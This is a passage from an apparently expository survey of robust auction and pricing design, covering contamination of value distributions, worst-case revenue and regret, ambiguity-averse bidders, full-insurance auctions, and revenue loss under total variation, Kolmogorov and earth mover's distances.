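The average of T is 5/24, so each bidder expects to pay T(v), as he did before, and has the same reasons to take part and tell the truth. The T terms cancel in the sum of the two payments, so the seller receives exactly 5/12 for every pair of values. Contamination cannot change this revenue as long as the bidders still trust F. But two bidders with values of zero would each have to pay about 0.21 for nothing. *Distributionally Robust Mechanism Design* (Koçyiğit, Iyengar and colleagues) describes earlier work by Bose and colleagues, who found that full insurance of this kind, for the seller or for the bidders, maximises worst-case revenue in several settings. Requiring voluntary participation at every combination of values rules out such insurance.

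At ε = 1 the estimate plays no role, and every mechanism that never pays bidders has the same worst-case revenue of zero. For a seller who knows only the range of values, Koçyiğit and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring that the item always go to the bidder who values it most and that the mechanism be Pareto robustly optimal, as the favoured-agent mechanisms are. Only the second-price auction without a reserve meets both requirements. With the uniform estimate, the recommended reserve therefore stays at 1/2 as contamination rises to 99.9% and disappears at 100%.

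### When the lowest value is above zero

Planning for the worst case can change the best price if every buyer will pay something. Suppose the estimate is uniform on [0.2, 1.2] and Q can be any distribution on the same range. Under the estimate, a price r in this range earns r(1.2−r), which peaks at 0.36 when r = 0.6. In the worst case for any price above 0.2, every buyer drawn from Q has a value of 0.2 and doesn't buy, so revenue is (1−ε)r(1.2−r). The factor 1−ε is the same for all these prices, so 0.6 is still the best of them. A price of exactly 0.2 always sells and earns 0.2, which is more than 0.36(1−ε) when ε is above 4/9.

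| ε | Worst case, price 0.6 | Worst case, price 0.4 | Worst case, price 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.200 |

The seller switches prices when 0.36(1−ε) = 0.2, which gives ε = 4/9, or about 0.44. Below that level she charges the same price as if she fully trusted her estimate, and above it she cuts that price by two thirds. She never has a reason to charge a price in between. Choosing the price at random doesn't help either, because the worst-case revenue of a random price is the average of the worst-case revenues of the prices it is drawn from.

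The switching point depends heavily on the lowest possible value. For an estimate that is uniform from a to a+1, with a below 1, the switch happens at ε = ((1−a)/(1+a))². This is 11% if a is 0.5 and 96% if a is 0.01. Sellers tend to know least about the lowest value, since buyers who value an item that little may never have appeared in their records.

Competition also lowers the ε at which the seller should switch. With two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0.2, 1.2], a second-price auction earns 0.576 with a reserve of 0.6 and 0.533 with no reserve above the lowest value. The reserve adds only 0.043 when the estimate is right, and it puts the guaranteed 0.2 at risk. A seller choosing among second-price auctions should drop the reserve once ε exceeds about 18%.

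The cautious price of 0.2 has its own weakness. Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if the mechanism still approximately achieves it under distributions just outside the ambiguity set. In their simplest example of failure, a seller knows only that the buyer's median value is λ. Posting λ guarantees her λ/2, but if the median is slightly lower, she may sell nothing. Similarly, if the contaminated buyers will pay only 0.199, they all refuse the price of 0.2, and at ε = 0.5 the seller earns 0.10 instead of the guaranteed 0.20. A price of 0.6 would have earned at least 0.18. Its guarantee still holds under the same small error because it already assumes that contaminated buyers refuse.

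### Regret, or a chosen contaminant

Under the worst-case revenue criterion, the seller's greatest problem is a buyer who would never have paid much. No seller could have earned much from that buyer, so he provides little evidence about whether her price was good. Carroll calls the worst-case profit criterion "uninteresting" when the buyer's value may be zero, and notes that Bergemann and Schlag studied regret instead.

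The contamination formula works for regret as well, with the maximum in place of the minimum:

(1−ε) × (average regret under F) + ε × (maximum regret).

When values lie between 0 and 1, the random price has a higher average regret than the price of 1/2 (0.300 against 0.25) but a lower maximum regret (0.368 against 0.5). Its worst-case regret under contamination is therefore lower once ε exceeds about 28%, but its worst-case revenue is never higher.

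The seller has reason to adjust her price well before that. Suppose she charges 0.55 with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws a price uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55. Her revenue under the uniform estimate falls only from 0.250 to 0.248, because revenue is almost flat near the best price, but her maximum regret falls from 0.50 to 0.46. At 10% contamination, this policy is better than charging 1/2. In the working paper *Robust Monopoly Pricing: The Case of Regret* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2005), a seller who minimises regret near an estimated distribution always randomises.

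Minimising maximum regret also makes the pricing rule depend much less on the lowest value. When values lie between 0.2 and 1.2, the rule draws a price between 0.441 and 1.2. Its maximum regret is 0.441, compared with 1.0 for the price of 0.2, and it earns 0.288 if the uniform estimate is right. The rule would be the same if the lowest value were 0.1. But if the lowest value is high enough, regret guarantees become fragile too. For values between 1/2 and 1, the rule charges exactly 1/2 in 31% of cases and its maximum regret is 0.347. Ball and Kattwinkel show that a buyer with a value just below 1/2 never buys, so the seller's regret jumps to almost 0.5. They propose planning for all distributions within a small distance of the original set, which spreads the prices that were bunched at 1/2 over an interval below it.

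The other option is to choose a particular B, as in the contamination tests. The ε share of the payoff then depends on what a mechanism earns across all of B, so mechanisms that tie in the worst case can receive different scores. However, B may be the wrong distribution, and good results under B do not guarantee good results under another Q. A researcher can address this by reporting the worst-case formula next to the test result, which requires no further optimisation.

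Some problems need neither remedy. Carroll mentions work by Sarah Auster on a seller whose cost of supplying the item depends on the buyer's type, where designing for the worst case over all possible types is still a meaningful problem.

### Neighbourhoods that allow small shifts

Contamination multiplies the estimated revenue of every price by the same factor, so the best price stays the same until the jump. With other ambiguity sets, the best price changes gradually. In *Robust monopoly pricing* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2011), the true distribution lies in a neighbourhood of a model distribution, and the price is lower than it would be without uncertainty.

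Their neighbourhood uses the Prokhorov distance, which allows two kinds of error. A small share of buyers, δ, can have any values, as under contamination, and everyone else's values can be off by up to δ. With a uniform estimate on [0,1], the worst case for a price r is that a share δ of buyers drop out and everyone else's value is δ lower than expected. The probability of a sale falls to 1 − r − 2δ, and the best price is 1/2 − δ. The seller lowers her price to keep the buyers who were only just willing to pay the original price. Bergemann and Schlag find that the price also falls for a seller who minimises maximum regret, although contamination alone raised the average price in the example above.

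Baik and Hwang use sets of distributions around an estimate to compare auction formats. In their main model, the seller doubts the estimate but the bidders do not. If the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution under the estimate, Myerson's theory implies that the standard formats all earn the same on average. Baik and Hwang show that the worst-case revenue of the first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, is at least as high as that of the second-price auction.

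The reason is that, in the worst case, low values are more common than the seller estimated. The winner of a second-price auction pays little when his rival's value is low, while the winner of a first-price auction pays his own bid regardless of his rival's value. Suppose the seller estimates that two bidders' values are uniform, and the true density may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the estimated density. Both auctions earn 1/3 if the estimate is right. In the worst case, the first-price auction earns 0.285 and the second-price auction 0.236. The insurance scheme described earlier relies more heavily on this effect, since each bidder pays more when his rival's value is low.

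This ranking reverses the classic one for bidders with positively related values, where the second-price auction earns more because the price the winner pays rises with his rival's value. Baik and Hwang find that when the seller faces both ambiguity and positively related values, either auction can earn more.

Both auctions have a worst-case revenue of (1−ε)/3 under the contamination set itself. The set has no upper bound on the density, so in the worst case, a share ε of the probability lies arbitrarily close to the point where both values are zero. Neither auction earns anything there.

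## What if the bidders themselves doubt the distribution?

When truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, bidders' doubts about the distribution don't change their bids, because reporting truthfully is best under every distribution, including the worst one a bidder can imagine.

Bidders' doubts matter if a mechanism gives them a reason to take part and tell the truth only on average over their rivals' values. In Myerson's mechanism with side bets, the low bidder pays 30 if his rival is high and receives 15 if his rival is low. He breaks even only because he puts the chance of a high rival at 1/3. Suppose he thinks this estimate may be 10% contaminated, and he judges each option by its worst case. If he takes part, the worst case is that the chance of a high rival is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4. He would then expect to lose 3, so he stays away.

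### Insuring the bidders

A seller can also profit from her bidders' doubts. Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006), in *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, consider a seller who trusts F and two bidders who each apply the maxmin rule to a set of distributions that includes F. They prove that she can always do at least as well with a full-insurance auction, in which a bidder's payoff depends on his own value but not on his rival's report, so he is equally well off whether he wins or loses.

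The proof starts from any auction in which bidders take part and tell the truth. For each value v, let K(v) be the bidder's worst-case expected payoff. The seller adjusts the bidder's payments so that the bidder gets exactly K(v) whatever his rival reports. This raises his payment where his payoff would have been above K(v) and lowers it where his payoff would have been below.

1. By his own reckoning, an honest bidder is as well off as before, so he still takes part.
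2. The adjustment costs him nothing on average under his worst-case distribution, and zero or more under every other distribution in his set. A bidder with a different value who imitated him would face the same adjustment, so lying becomes no more attractive.
3. The seller's F is in the bidder's set, so by her reckoning she collects zero or more from the adjustment.

The seller gains strictly if F is not a worst case for some of the bidders. When the bidders' set of distributions is the contamination set of F, this condition holds unless they already have full insurance, so Bose and colleagues conclude that only a full-insurance auction can be optimal.

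For example, suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values uniform on [0, 1], and their ε is 0.2. A bidder with value 0.8 earns 0.32 on average under F. In his worst case, a rival drawn from the contaminating distribution always outbids him, so he earns (1 − 0.2) × 0.32 = 0.256 on average. If the seller guarantees him 0.256, he is satisfied and she keeps the other 0.064.

### The effect on revenue

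A bidder's information rent is the payoff that the seller has to leave him because only he knows his value. Let u(v) be the rent of an insured bidder with value v, and suppose the item always goes to the higher of two uniform values. If this bidder claims a slightly lower value w, he gets u(w), plus an extra v − w whenever he wins. He wins with probability w under F, but in his worst case only with probability (1−ε)w. To keep him honest, the seller needs

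u(v) ≥ u(w) + (v − w)(1−ε)w.

The rent therefore has to rise with slope at least (1−ε)v, where ordinary bidders would require a slope of v. (The temptation to exaggerate also sets an upper limit on the slope, which is (1−ε)v + ε.) The seller chooses the lowest slope and gives a bidder with value zero nothing, so u(v) = (1−ε)v²/2. This averages (1−ε)/6 per bidder, or (1−ε)/3 for the two together. Since the higher value averages 2/3, her revenue is

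2/3 − (1−ε)/3 = (1+ε)/3.

Bidders' doubts thus raise revenue from 1/3 towards 2/3, where the seller takes the entire surplus. Bose and colleagues' general revenue formula gives the same figure.

The seller can do better still by setting a reserve. In their solution, the virtual value becomes v − (1−ε)(1−F(v))/f(v), which is zero at (1−ε)/(2−ε) for uniform values.

| Bidders' ε | Revenue without a reserve | Best reserve | Revenue with best reserve |
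|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.474 | 0.434 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.453 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.519 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.667 |

The reserve falls because the seller excludes buyers with low values only to reduce the rents of those with higher values, and those rents are now smaller. The item therefore sells more often when bidders have more doubt.

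One way to run this auction is to have the highest bidder win and pay his own bid, and to give everyone who bids above the reserve, r, a gift that grows with his bid. With uniform values, the gift for a bid of b is (1−ε)(b²−r²)/2. Without a reserve and with ε = 0.2, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.8 and receives 0.256. If he wins, he pays a net 0.544, so he gains 0.256 whether he wins or loses.

Sellers rarely pay losing bidders, although Bose and colleagues mention the Amsterdam auction, which gives the losing bidder a premium. Baik and Hwang (2021), in *Auction design with ambiguity*, therefore ask which auction is best when losers cannot be paid. They find that the first-price auction is optimal among auctions that always sell to the bidder with the highest value. But under contamination it earns no more than the second-price auction. A bidder with value v who bids b in a first-price auction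 gains v − b if he wins, and his doubts multiply his chance of winning by 1−ε, whatever he bids. So his best bid stays at v/2, and revenue stays at 1/3.

Doubt lowers revenue in an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids. A bidder is certain to pay but less confident of winning, so he bids (1−ε)v²/2 and the seller earns (1−ε)/3. With ε = 0.2, revenue is 0.267 in an all-pay auction, 0.333 in a first- or second-price auction, and 0.400 with full insurance.

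### Lowering the price in small steps

In the optimal auction above, bidders with high values keep a substantial rent when ε is small. *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity* (Bose and Daripa, 2009) shows that a seller can take almost all of this rent, however small ε is, by running the auction over time. She publishes a list of falling prices. At each price she approaches the two bidders one after the other, in random order and in secret, and the first to accept gets the item.

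In their example with uniform values and ε = 0.2, the first price is 0.950 and the next is 0.945. A bidder with value 0.97 can gain 0.020 for certain by buying now, or wait and try for 0.025 at the next price. If he trusted F, he would put the risk of losing the item by waiting at about 2%, and he would wait. But a bidder with doubts puts that risk at more than 20%, so waiting is worth less than 0.020 to him and he buys now.

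The seller can exploit this by making the price steps smaller. Smaller steps reduce an ordinary bidder's gain and risk from waiting at about the same rate, but the risk for a bidder with doubts never falls below ε. After the first price, a buyer's gain is always less than the price step divided by ε, which is 0.025 in the example. With small enough steps and a low enough final price, revenue approaches 2/3 for any ε above zero, compared with only 1/3 if ε were zero.

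The revelation principle, under which a one-off report of values can reproduce any auction, fails here because bidders do not carry out the plans they would have made in advance. Before the auction, a bidder choosing between buying at 0.60 and waiting for 0.55 faces the same worst case under both plans, which is that a rival buys earlier. His doubts reduce the value of both plans by the same proportion, so they don't affect his choice. Once the price reaches 0.60 with the item unsold, buying is safe and only waiting exposes him to his worst case. If he could commit to a plan at the start, he would keep at least the rent that the best one-off auction leaves him.

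Bose and Daripa point out that full extraction fails if the seller instead offers each price to both bidders at once and draws lots when both accept, because a bidder who accepts may then still lose the item. It also fails if the bidders consider only finitely many contaminating distributions, because the risk they fear of losing the item between two prices then shrinks with the price step. However, the seller does not need to know F exactly, and a lower bound on ε is enough.

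Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, use the same idea to get a buyer and a seller to trade when each knows only their own value. Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved that, when the traders have no doubts about the distribution, no mechanism with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy can make trade happen exactly when the buyer values the item more. In Bose and Mutuswami's mechanism, a third party reads out falling prices and, at each one, asks the seller whether she will stay in and then the buyer whether he accepts. The seller stays in until the price drops below her value. The buyer fears that she will withdraw if he waits for the next price, so he accepts at a price just below his value.

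Almost every worthwhile trade then takes place, even at small ε. But the seller gets nearly all the gains, so the mechanism does not suit a designer who also wants to divide them fairly. Bose and Mutuswami have no general result for goods traded in variable quantities, where accepting a price no longer gives the buyer a guaranteed payoff.

### A buyer who doubts the quality

Doubt can also change a contract when its designer has the doubts. *Robust contracting under common value uncertainty* (Auster, 2018) studies a buyer who makes an offer for a good whose quality only the seller knows. Higher quality makes the good more valuable to both. The buyer maximises the weighted sum from the previous section, with weight 1−ε on his estimate and ε on the worst case.

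Suppose a good is worth c to the seller and c + 0.5 to the buyer, who estimates that c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the buyer trusts this estimate, his best offer is a price of 0.5. A seller with c up to 0.5 accepts, and the buyer gains c, so his expected gain is 0.125. He gains almost nothing if c is very low, and nothing if the seller refuses.

A buyer who cares only about the worst case offers a menu of prices, each with its own probability of trade. A seller with c = 0 is certain to trade, at a price of 0.43, while a seller with c = 1 trades at a price of 1, but with a probability of only 13.5%. Sellers of poor goods don't claim the high price because they would probably not trade. The buyer's expected gain is 0.068 whatever the quality, so errors in his estimate of the distribution don't change it.

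At intermediate levels of doubt, the best contract combines the two. At ε = 0.5, sellers with c up to 0.31 always trade, at one base price. Above that cutoff, the probability of trade drops to 39% and then declines to about 10% for the best goods.

| Contract | Average gain if the estimate is right | Worst-case gain | Weighted sum at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
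| Mixed form | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| Full menu | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

With these values, the buyer should keep the posted price up to ε = 0.26 and offer the full menu from 0.73. In the earlier example with buyers' values between 0.2 and 1.2, the seller's best price stayed the same and then jumped. Here the contract changes gradually, because the buyer can protect himself against poor quality and refusals by varying the probability of trade. Auster finds that if the good were worth the same to the buyer at every quality, the safest contract would be a single price that every seller accepts.

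### If the bidders think differently

Full insurance and the falling price list both assume that bidders think in a particular way, and the seller may be wrong about this, for example by overestimating their doubts. Suppose she runs the gift auction designed for ε = 0.2, with its reserve of 0.444, but the bidders trust F completely. They then bid less than their values, and in the new equilibrium she earns 0.414. The best second-price auction would have earned 0.417, so she risks 0.003 for a possible gain of 0.036. With the falling price list she would earn only about 1/3 from such bidders, because it becomes an ordinary first-price auction with almost no reserve.

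Certainty about a rival's bid does more damage. A bidder who has no use for the item but feels sure that his rival will bid 1 can bid 0.99 in the gift auction, lose, and collect 0.31. Bidders with the doubts that Bose and colleagues assume would not try this, because they would fear winning. Bidders may also be cautious because they are risk-averse, meaning that they dislike uncertain payoffs even when they know the probabilities. Bose and colleagues note that if such bidders care only about their net gain, full insurance earns no more than a second-price auction and strictly less than a first-price one.

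Insuring the bidders also exposes the seller to errors in her own estimate. Suppose some auctions have values drawn from B^ρ, where each value is 0 or 1, while the bidders keep the same beliefs. When both values are 1, a second-price auction earns 1, but the gift auction earns 0.36 because the seller pays two gifts of 0.32. At ρ = +1, the second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns more than the gift auction once about 10% of auctions come from B^ρ. At ρ = 0 this threshold is about 34%, and at ρ = −1 the gift auction earns more at any percentage.

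Pham and Yamashita (2023), in *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors*, generalize the objection. They consider a seller who trusts her own estimate but knows only that each bidder's prior is close to it. In their example, two bidders have correlated values of 1 or 2. If everyone shares the seller's prior, a second-price auction with side bets captures the whole surplus, 5/3 on average. They then move some of the possible values in the bidders' priors very slightly, so that each bidder can infer his rival's value from his own exact value. However small the change, both bidders now stay away and revenue falls to zero, while a second-price auction without side bets would still earn 4/3.

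They prove that, under a mild condition on the seller's estimate, no mechanism guarantees more revenue over all such nearby priors than the best dominant-strategy auction. Two priors can be close overall and still imply very different beliefs once a bidder has learned his own value. A gift auction could still earn more from bidders whose attitudes the seller knows well, but she would need evidence about those attitudes, which data on past values do not supply.

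Another model of doubt also leads back to dominant strategies. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (2014) summarises work by Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon on mechanisms with a single participant. If different types have overlapping sets of beliefs, then under a technical condition honesty must be the best choice in every possible state of the world, not only on average. The seller then cannot profit from the participant's pessimism.

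This objection applies less to Auster's contract, because the buyer who designs it knows his own doubts and the seller knows the quality. In a version with two quality levels, Auster replaces the strict worst case with a milder form of ambiguity aversion. The best contract then lies between those for a buyer without doubts and a buyer who considers only the worst case.

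## How much can an inaccurate estimate cost?

If a mechanism's payoff always lies between 0 and some maximum M, contamination at level ε changes its average payoff by at most εM. The average payoff under contamination is (1 − ε)u_F + εu_B, where u_F and u_B are the average payoffs under F and B. It differs from u_F by ε(u_B − u_F), which is at most εM in absolute value because u_F and u_B both lie between 0 and M.

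The same limit applies to what the seller loses by not knowing the true distribution, as long as the same mechanisms are available under every distribution. Dupačová's bounds imply that this loss is at most ε(φ(1) − N_B), where φ(1) is the best payoff under B and N_B is what the nominal mechanism earns under B. This bound is never more than εM.

The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose the seller believes every buyer has a value of 1, but buyers from B have a value of 0.99. At ε = 0.1, her price of 1 earns 0.90, while a price of 0.99 would earn 0.99. She loses 0.09, and the bound is 0.10. In the earlier example with the uniform estimate, the loss at the same contamination level was only 0.0007.

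But the bound is a fraction of M, which can be much larger than the seller's revenue. The uniform seller earns 0.25 and M is 1, so under the bound, 10% contamination could cost her up to 40% of her revenue. If a rare buyer might pay 3, the bound would be 0.3, which is more than her entire revenue.

### Corrupted records and unexpected buyers

If values have no upper limit, the bound is useless, and a few bad records can cost a seller nearly all her revenue. Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions*, give an example with one buyer whose value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. He accepts a price r with probability e^(−r), so the best price is 1, which earns 1/e, or about 0.37. Suppose someone changes the lowest 1% of the values in the seller's records to 100. According to the records, a price of 100 then earns 1.00 and a price of 1 earns only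 0.38, so a seller who trusts them charges 100. Real buyers accept that price with probability e^(−100), so she earns practically nothing. A smaller share α of bad records has the same effect if the false value is 1/α.

Here, as in Huber's problem, the records are wrong but the buyers have not changed, whereas in a stress test the buyers change. Blanchet and colleagues also distinguish a third source of error: a finite set of records never exactly matches the distribution behind it.

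When values are bounded, the first two situations cost about the same. Suppose the records follow (1−α)F + αQ, the true distribution is F, and the seller uses the mechanism that is best for the records. Any revenue she loses on F, relative to the best mechanism for F, must be recovered on Q, where she can gain at most M. Since F has weight 1−α in the records and Q has weight α, her loss on F is at most αM/(1−α). With 10% contamination, the bound is 0.111M for corrupted records and 0.100M for unexpected buyers.

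The two situations are very different when values are unbounded. Unexpected buyers can take away at most a share ε of the nominal revenue, because the buyers from F pay what they always did. Suppose the exponential seller has accurate records and charges 1, but 1% of her buyers turn out to have a value of 100. She earns 0.374, slightly more than she expected, while an informed seller would have charged 100 and earned 1.00. She misses most of the possible revenue but keeps her original revenue, which the seller with corrupted records lost.

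### Distances between distributions

Most theorems about inaccurate estimates assume that the true distribution lies within some distance of the estimate. Three distances are common:

- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any one event.
- Kolmogorov distance considers only events of the form "the value is at most x". For a seller, it is the largest error in the share of buyers who would accept a given price.
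- Earth mover's distance is the smallest average amount by which values have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The following pairs show how much these measures can differ. The contamination level is the smallest ε for which the true distribution is a mixture with weight 1 − ε on the estimate and weight ε on another distribution.

| Estimate | True distribution | Contamination level | Total variation | Kolmogorov | Earth mover's |
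|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Buyers with value 0.49 replace a random 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | The top 10% have value 0 instead | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Every value rounded up to a multiple of 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| All values are 1 | All values are 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Buyers with value 100 replace a random 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

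Every distribution in the contamination set at level ε lies within total variation distance ε of the estimate, and every distribution within total variation distance ε also lies within Kolmogorov distance ε. Neither statement holds in reverse. If the top tenth of buyers disappear, the new distribution is within total variation distance 0.10 of the estimate but outside the contamination set at every level below 1.

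Earth mover's distance does not fit into this order. If values lie between 0 and M, a total variation distance of ε implies an earth mover's distance of at most εM. Without an upper limit on values, total variation distance does not bound earth mover's distance, as the last row shows. A small earth mover's distance does not imply a small total variation distance either. If all values fall from 1 to 0.99, the earth mover's distance is only 0.01, but the total variation distance is the largest possible.

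### Errors in the probabilities

*On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues, 2023) extends the εM bound from contamination to total variation. If two distributions are within total variation distance δ, one can draw pairs of values, one from each distribution, that agree with probability at least 1−δ. A fixed mechanism's payoff can differ only when the pair disagrees, and then by at most M, so its average payoffs under the two distributions differ by at most δM. The bound holds even if the bidders' values are correlated, and it applies to revenue, welfare or any other bounded objective.

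The theorem bounds the nominal mechanism's loss against the benchmark by 2δM, twice the bound for contamination, because total variation lets particular buyers leave as well as new ones arrive. If the nominal mechanism did better than its rival on the buyers who leave, losing them can add up to δM to the loss, and the arrivals can add as much again. Contamination removes buyers of every type in the same proportion, so the nominal mechanism is still the best one for those who remain.

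To show that the theorem is tight, Makur and colleagues use a buyer whose value is always M under the estimate but is actually 0 with probability δ. The revenue from a price of M falls by δM, but M is still the best price, so the seller loses nothing against the benchmark. A seller with one buyer and a posted price never loses more than δM against the benchmark. The difference between what two prices earn varies by at most M across the buyer's possible values, so changing the value with probability δ changes the expected difference by at most δM.

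The theorem requires truthfulness and voluntary participation at every combination of values. Makur and colleagues have a weaker result for mechanisms in which truthful reporting is best only on average over the rivals' values. They illustrate it with two bidders who each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the first bidder reports 2, he gets the item for 1.5. If he reports 1, he gets it for 1 when his rival also reports 1, and otherwise the rival gets it for 2. A first bidder with value 2 gains 0.50 on average from either report. If the probability that the rival has value 1 is really 51%, he gains 0.51 by reporting 1, so he has an incentive to lie, but it is worth only 0.01.

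In general, if no value or payment exceeds H, all but a share q of a bidder's types can gain at most 8Hδ/q by lying. With δ = 0.001 and q = 0.1, at least 90% of types can gain at most 8% of H. The result still requires participation to be voluntary at every combination of values, so it does not cover Myerson's side bets.

If the bidders are independent and each of their n distributions is within total variation distance ε of the truth, the errors can add up, leaving the joint distribution up to nε from the truth. This does not happen in Wang and colleagues' mixture, because a single random draw decides whether the whole auction comes from F or B.

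Suppose a seller posts prices to buyers who arrive one after another, and wants the item to go to someone who values it highly. With accurate distributions and independent buyers, a well-chosen price secures at least half of the highest value on average, a result known as the prophet inequality. *Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors* (Dütting and Kesselheim, 2019) examines how much of such guarantees remains when the seller sets prices from inaccurate distributions. For errors measured in total variation, Makur and colleagues' theorem shows that the seller still secures half of the highest value, minus at most 1.5δM, even if the true values are correlated. With five independent buyers, each distribution off by at most 1%, and values up to 1, the deduction is at most 0.075.

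Makur and colleagues also consider He and Li's setting, in which the seller knows the distribution of each bidder's value but not how the values are correlated. Suppose the seller picks the auction with the best revenue guarantee under the estimated distributions. If each of the n estimates is off by at most ε, that auction's guarantee under the true distributions is at most 2nεM below the best possible.

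Total variation distance can be large even when an error barely changes revenue. Rounding values uniform on [0, 1] up to the next 0.01 gives a distance of 1, yet a price of 1/2 then earns 0.255 instead of 0.250. Kolmogorov distance avoids this problem. In *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence*, Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2019) prove that if n independent bidders have values up to H and each estimated distribution is within Kolmogorov distance ε of the truth, Myerson's optimal auction for the estimates loses at most a constant times nHε in revenue. They write revenue in terms of the probabilities that values fall in certain intervals, and a small Kolmogorov distance keeps all of these probabilities close to their true values.

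*Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a seller with one buyer and many past records. Each record may come from a different distribution, as long as each distribution is within Kolmogorov distance ε of the distribution of future buyers. The price that would have earned the most on the past records has a worst-case loss of order εM, and no other way of using the records achieves a better order.

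### Small errors in every value

A seller who believes that every buyer has a value of 1 charges 1, and if all values are really 0.99, she sells nothing. *Beyond IID* shows more generally that when the error is measured in earth mover's distance, the price that looks best on the records can lose an amount of order M, however small the error is. This happens because a buyer whose value is just below the posted price pays nothing. A shop deciding how much stock to order does not have this problem, because a small error in demand changes its costs only slightly.

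The seller can limit her loss by lowering her price. Suppose the earth mover's distance is at most w and she lowers the price by s. A buyer who would have paid the old price according to the estimate refuses the new one only if his true value is more than s below his estimated value. At most a share w/s of buyers can have values that far below the estimate, so lost sales cost her at most about Mw/s, and the lower price costs her at most s. The sum is smallest when s = √(Mw), and Besbes and colleagues prove that the unavoidable loss is of order √(Mw). If w is 0.01 and the seller estimates that every value is 1, she should charge 0.90. At worst, 10% of buyers have values just under 0.90, and she earns 0.81.

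A random price does better. *Revenue Maximization with Imprecise Distribution* (2019) proves that, unless the seller does best to charge the lowest possible value, the best guarantee among all mechanisms for a single buyer comes from a random price whose logarithm is uniform between two limits. In the example, the limits are about 0.862 and 1. A buyer with a value between them pays an average amount that rises linearly with his value, so revenue doesn't drop sharply if many buyers have values just below any one point. The seller's average revenue is at least 0.862, and is 0.929 if her estimate is right.

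The paper also gives a method for finding a nearly optimal reserve for a second-price auction with several identical bidders. It suggests that imprecise estimates may be one reason why auction revenue has risen when sellers, such as Yahoo, set reserves below the theoretical optimum.

The square root arises because the average error can be small even when the error for some buyers is large. An earth mover's distance of 0.01 allows 10% of values to be off by 0.1. Brustle and colleagues use the Lévy distance, which allows roughly the same two kinds of error as the Prokhorov distance in Bergemann and Schlag's work. At a Lévy distance of ε, the loss for a single item is again at most a constant times nHε, but the seller has to replace the nominal auction with the one that is optimal for the lowest distribution in the neighbourhood. An optimal auction for independent bidders never earns less when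 their values are higher than it was designed for, so the seller is guaranteed at least the auction's revenue under that lowest distribution.

With several items this argument fails, because higher values can reduce the best attainable revenue. Brustle and colleagues instead round the bids to a randomly placed grid, which turns small errors in values into small errors in probabilities. The resulting guarantee is much weaker. Honest bidding is only approximately optimal, and under the Prokhorov distance the bound on lost revenue shrinks with the fourth root of the error, so the seller has to reduce the error to a sixteenth to halve the bound.

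### Learning from corrupted records

If values are unbounded, a seller cannot protect herself against corrupted records without some assumption about the true distribution. Guo and colleagues consider two assumptions about its shape. The stronger, a monotone hazard rate, requires that f(v)/(1−F(v)) never fall as v increases. This ratio is the rate at which the remaining buyers drop out as the price rises past v. This assumption holds for uniform and exponential distributions. The weaker assumption is regularity, which allows many more buyers with very high values.

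With one buyer, a simple correction solves the problem in the exponential example. The seller subtracts α from the recorded share of buyers who would accept each price, then chooses the price that appears to earn the most. With α = 0.01, a price of 100 no longer appears to sell, and the best price is 1 again. If the records were clean, the correction would lower her price to about 0.97 and cost her less than 0.04% of her revenue.

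The same correction shows why the loss depends on the shape of the distribution. Let r* be the best price under the true distribution. If the records are within Kolmogorov distance α of that distribution, the corrected share of buyers who accept r* is at most 2α too low, so the seller loses at most 2αr*. If the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, at least 1/e of buyers accept r*, so r* is at most e times the best revenue, and the loss is at most about 5.4α times that revenue.

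If the distribution is only assumed to be regular, r* may be so high that hardly any buyers accept it, and an error of α could account for all the sales at that price. The seller then does better to charge a price that about a √α fraction of buyers accept, and her loss is then proportional to √α.

Guo and colleagues prove results of this kind for several independent bidders. Let α now be the sum of the errors in the bidders' distributions. With a monotone hazard rate, the seller loses a share of the best revenue that is proportional to α, apart from logarithmic factors. For regular distributions, she loses at most a share of 5√α. This bound guarantees her half of the best revenue at α = 0.01 and nothing at α = 0.04 or above. Matching lower bounds show that no auction can improve on these rates, even if the seller has unlimited records, though a constant smaller than 5 may be possible.

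To achieve these rates, the seller runs the optimal auction for the lowest distribution that has the assumed shape and lies within the permitted distance of her records. She can find this distribution by fitting a convex curve, because a distribution is regular exactly when 1/(1−F) is convex and has a monotone hazard rate exactly when −ln(1−F) is convex. In the version for finite samples, she corrects the recorded shares downwards, plots the relevant function, and replaces it with the highest convex curve that fits underneath. She needs on the order of 1/α² records for an error of α, or 10,000 for an error of 1%, before constants and logarithmic factors.

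### Repeated pricing with false feedback

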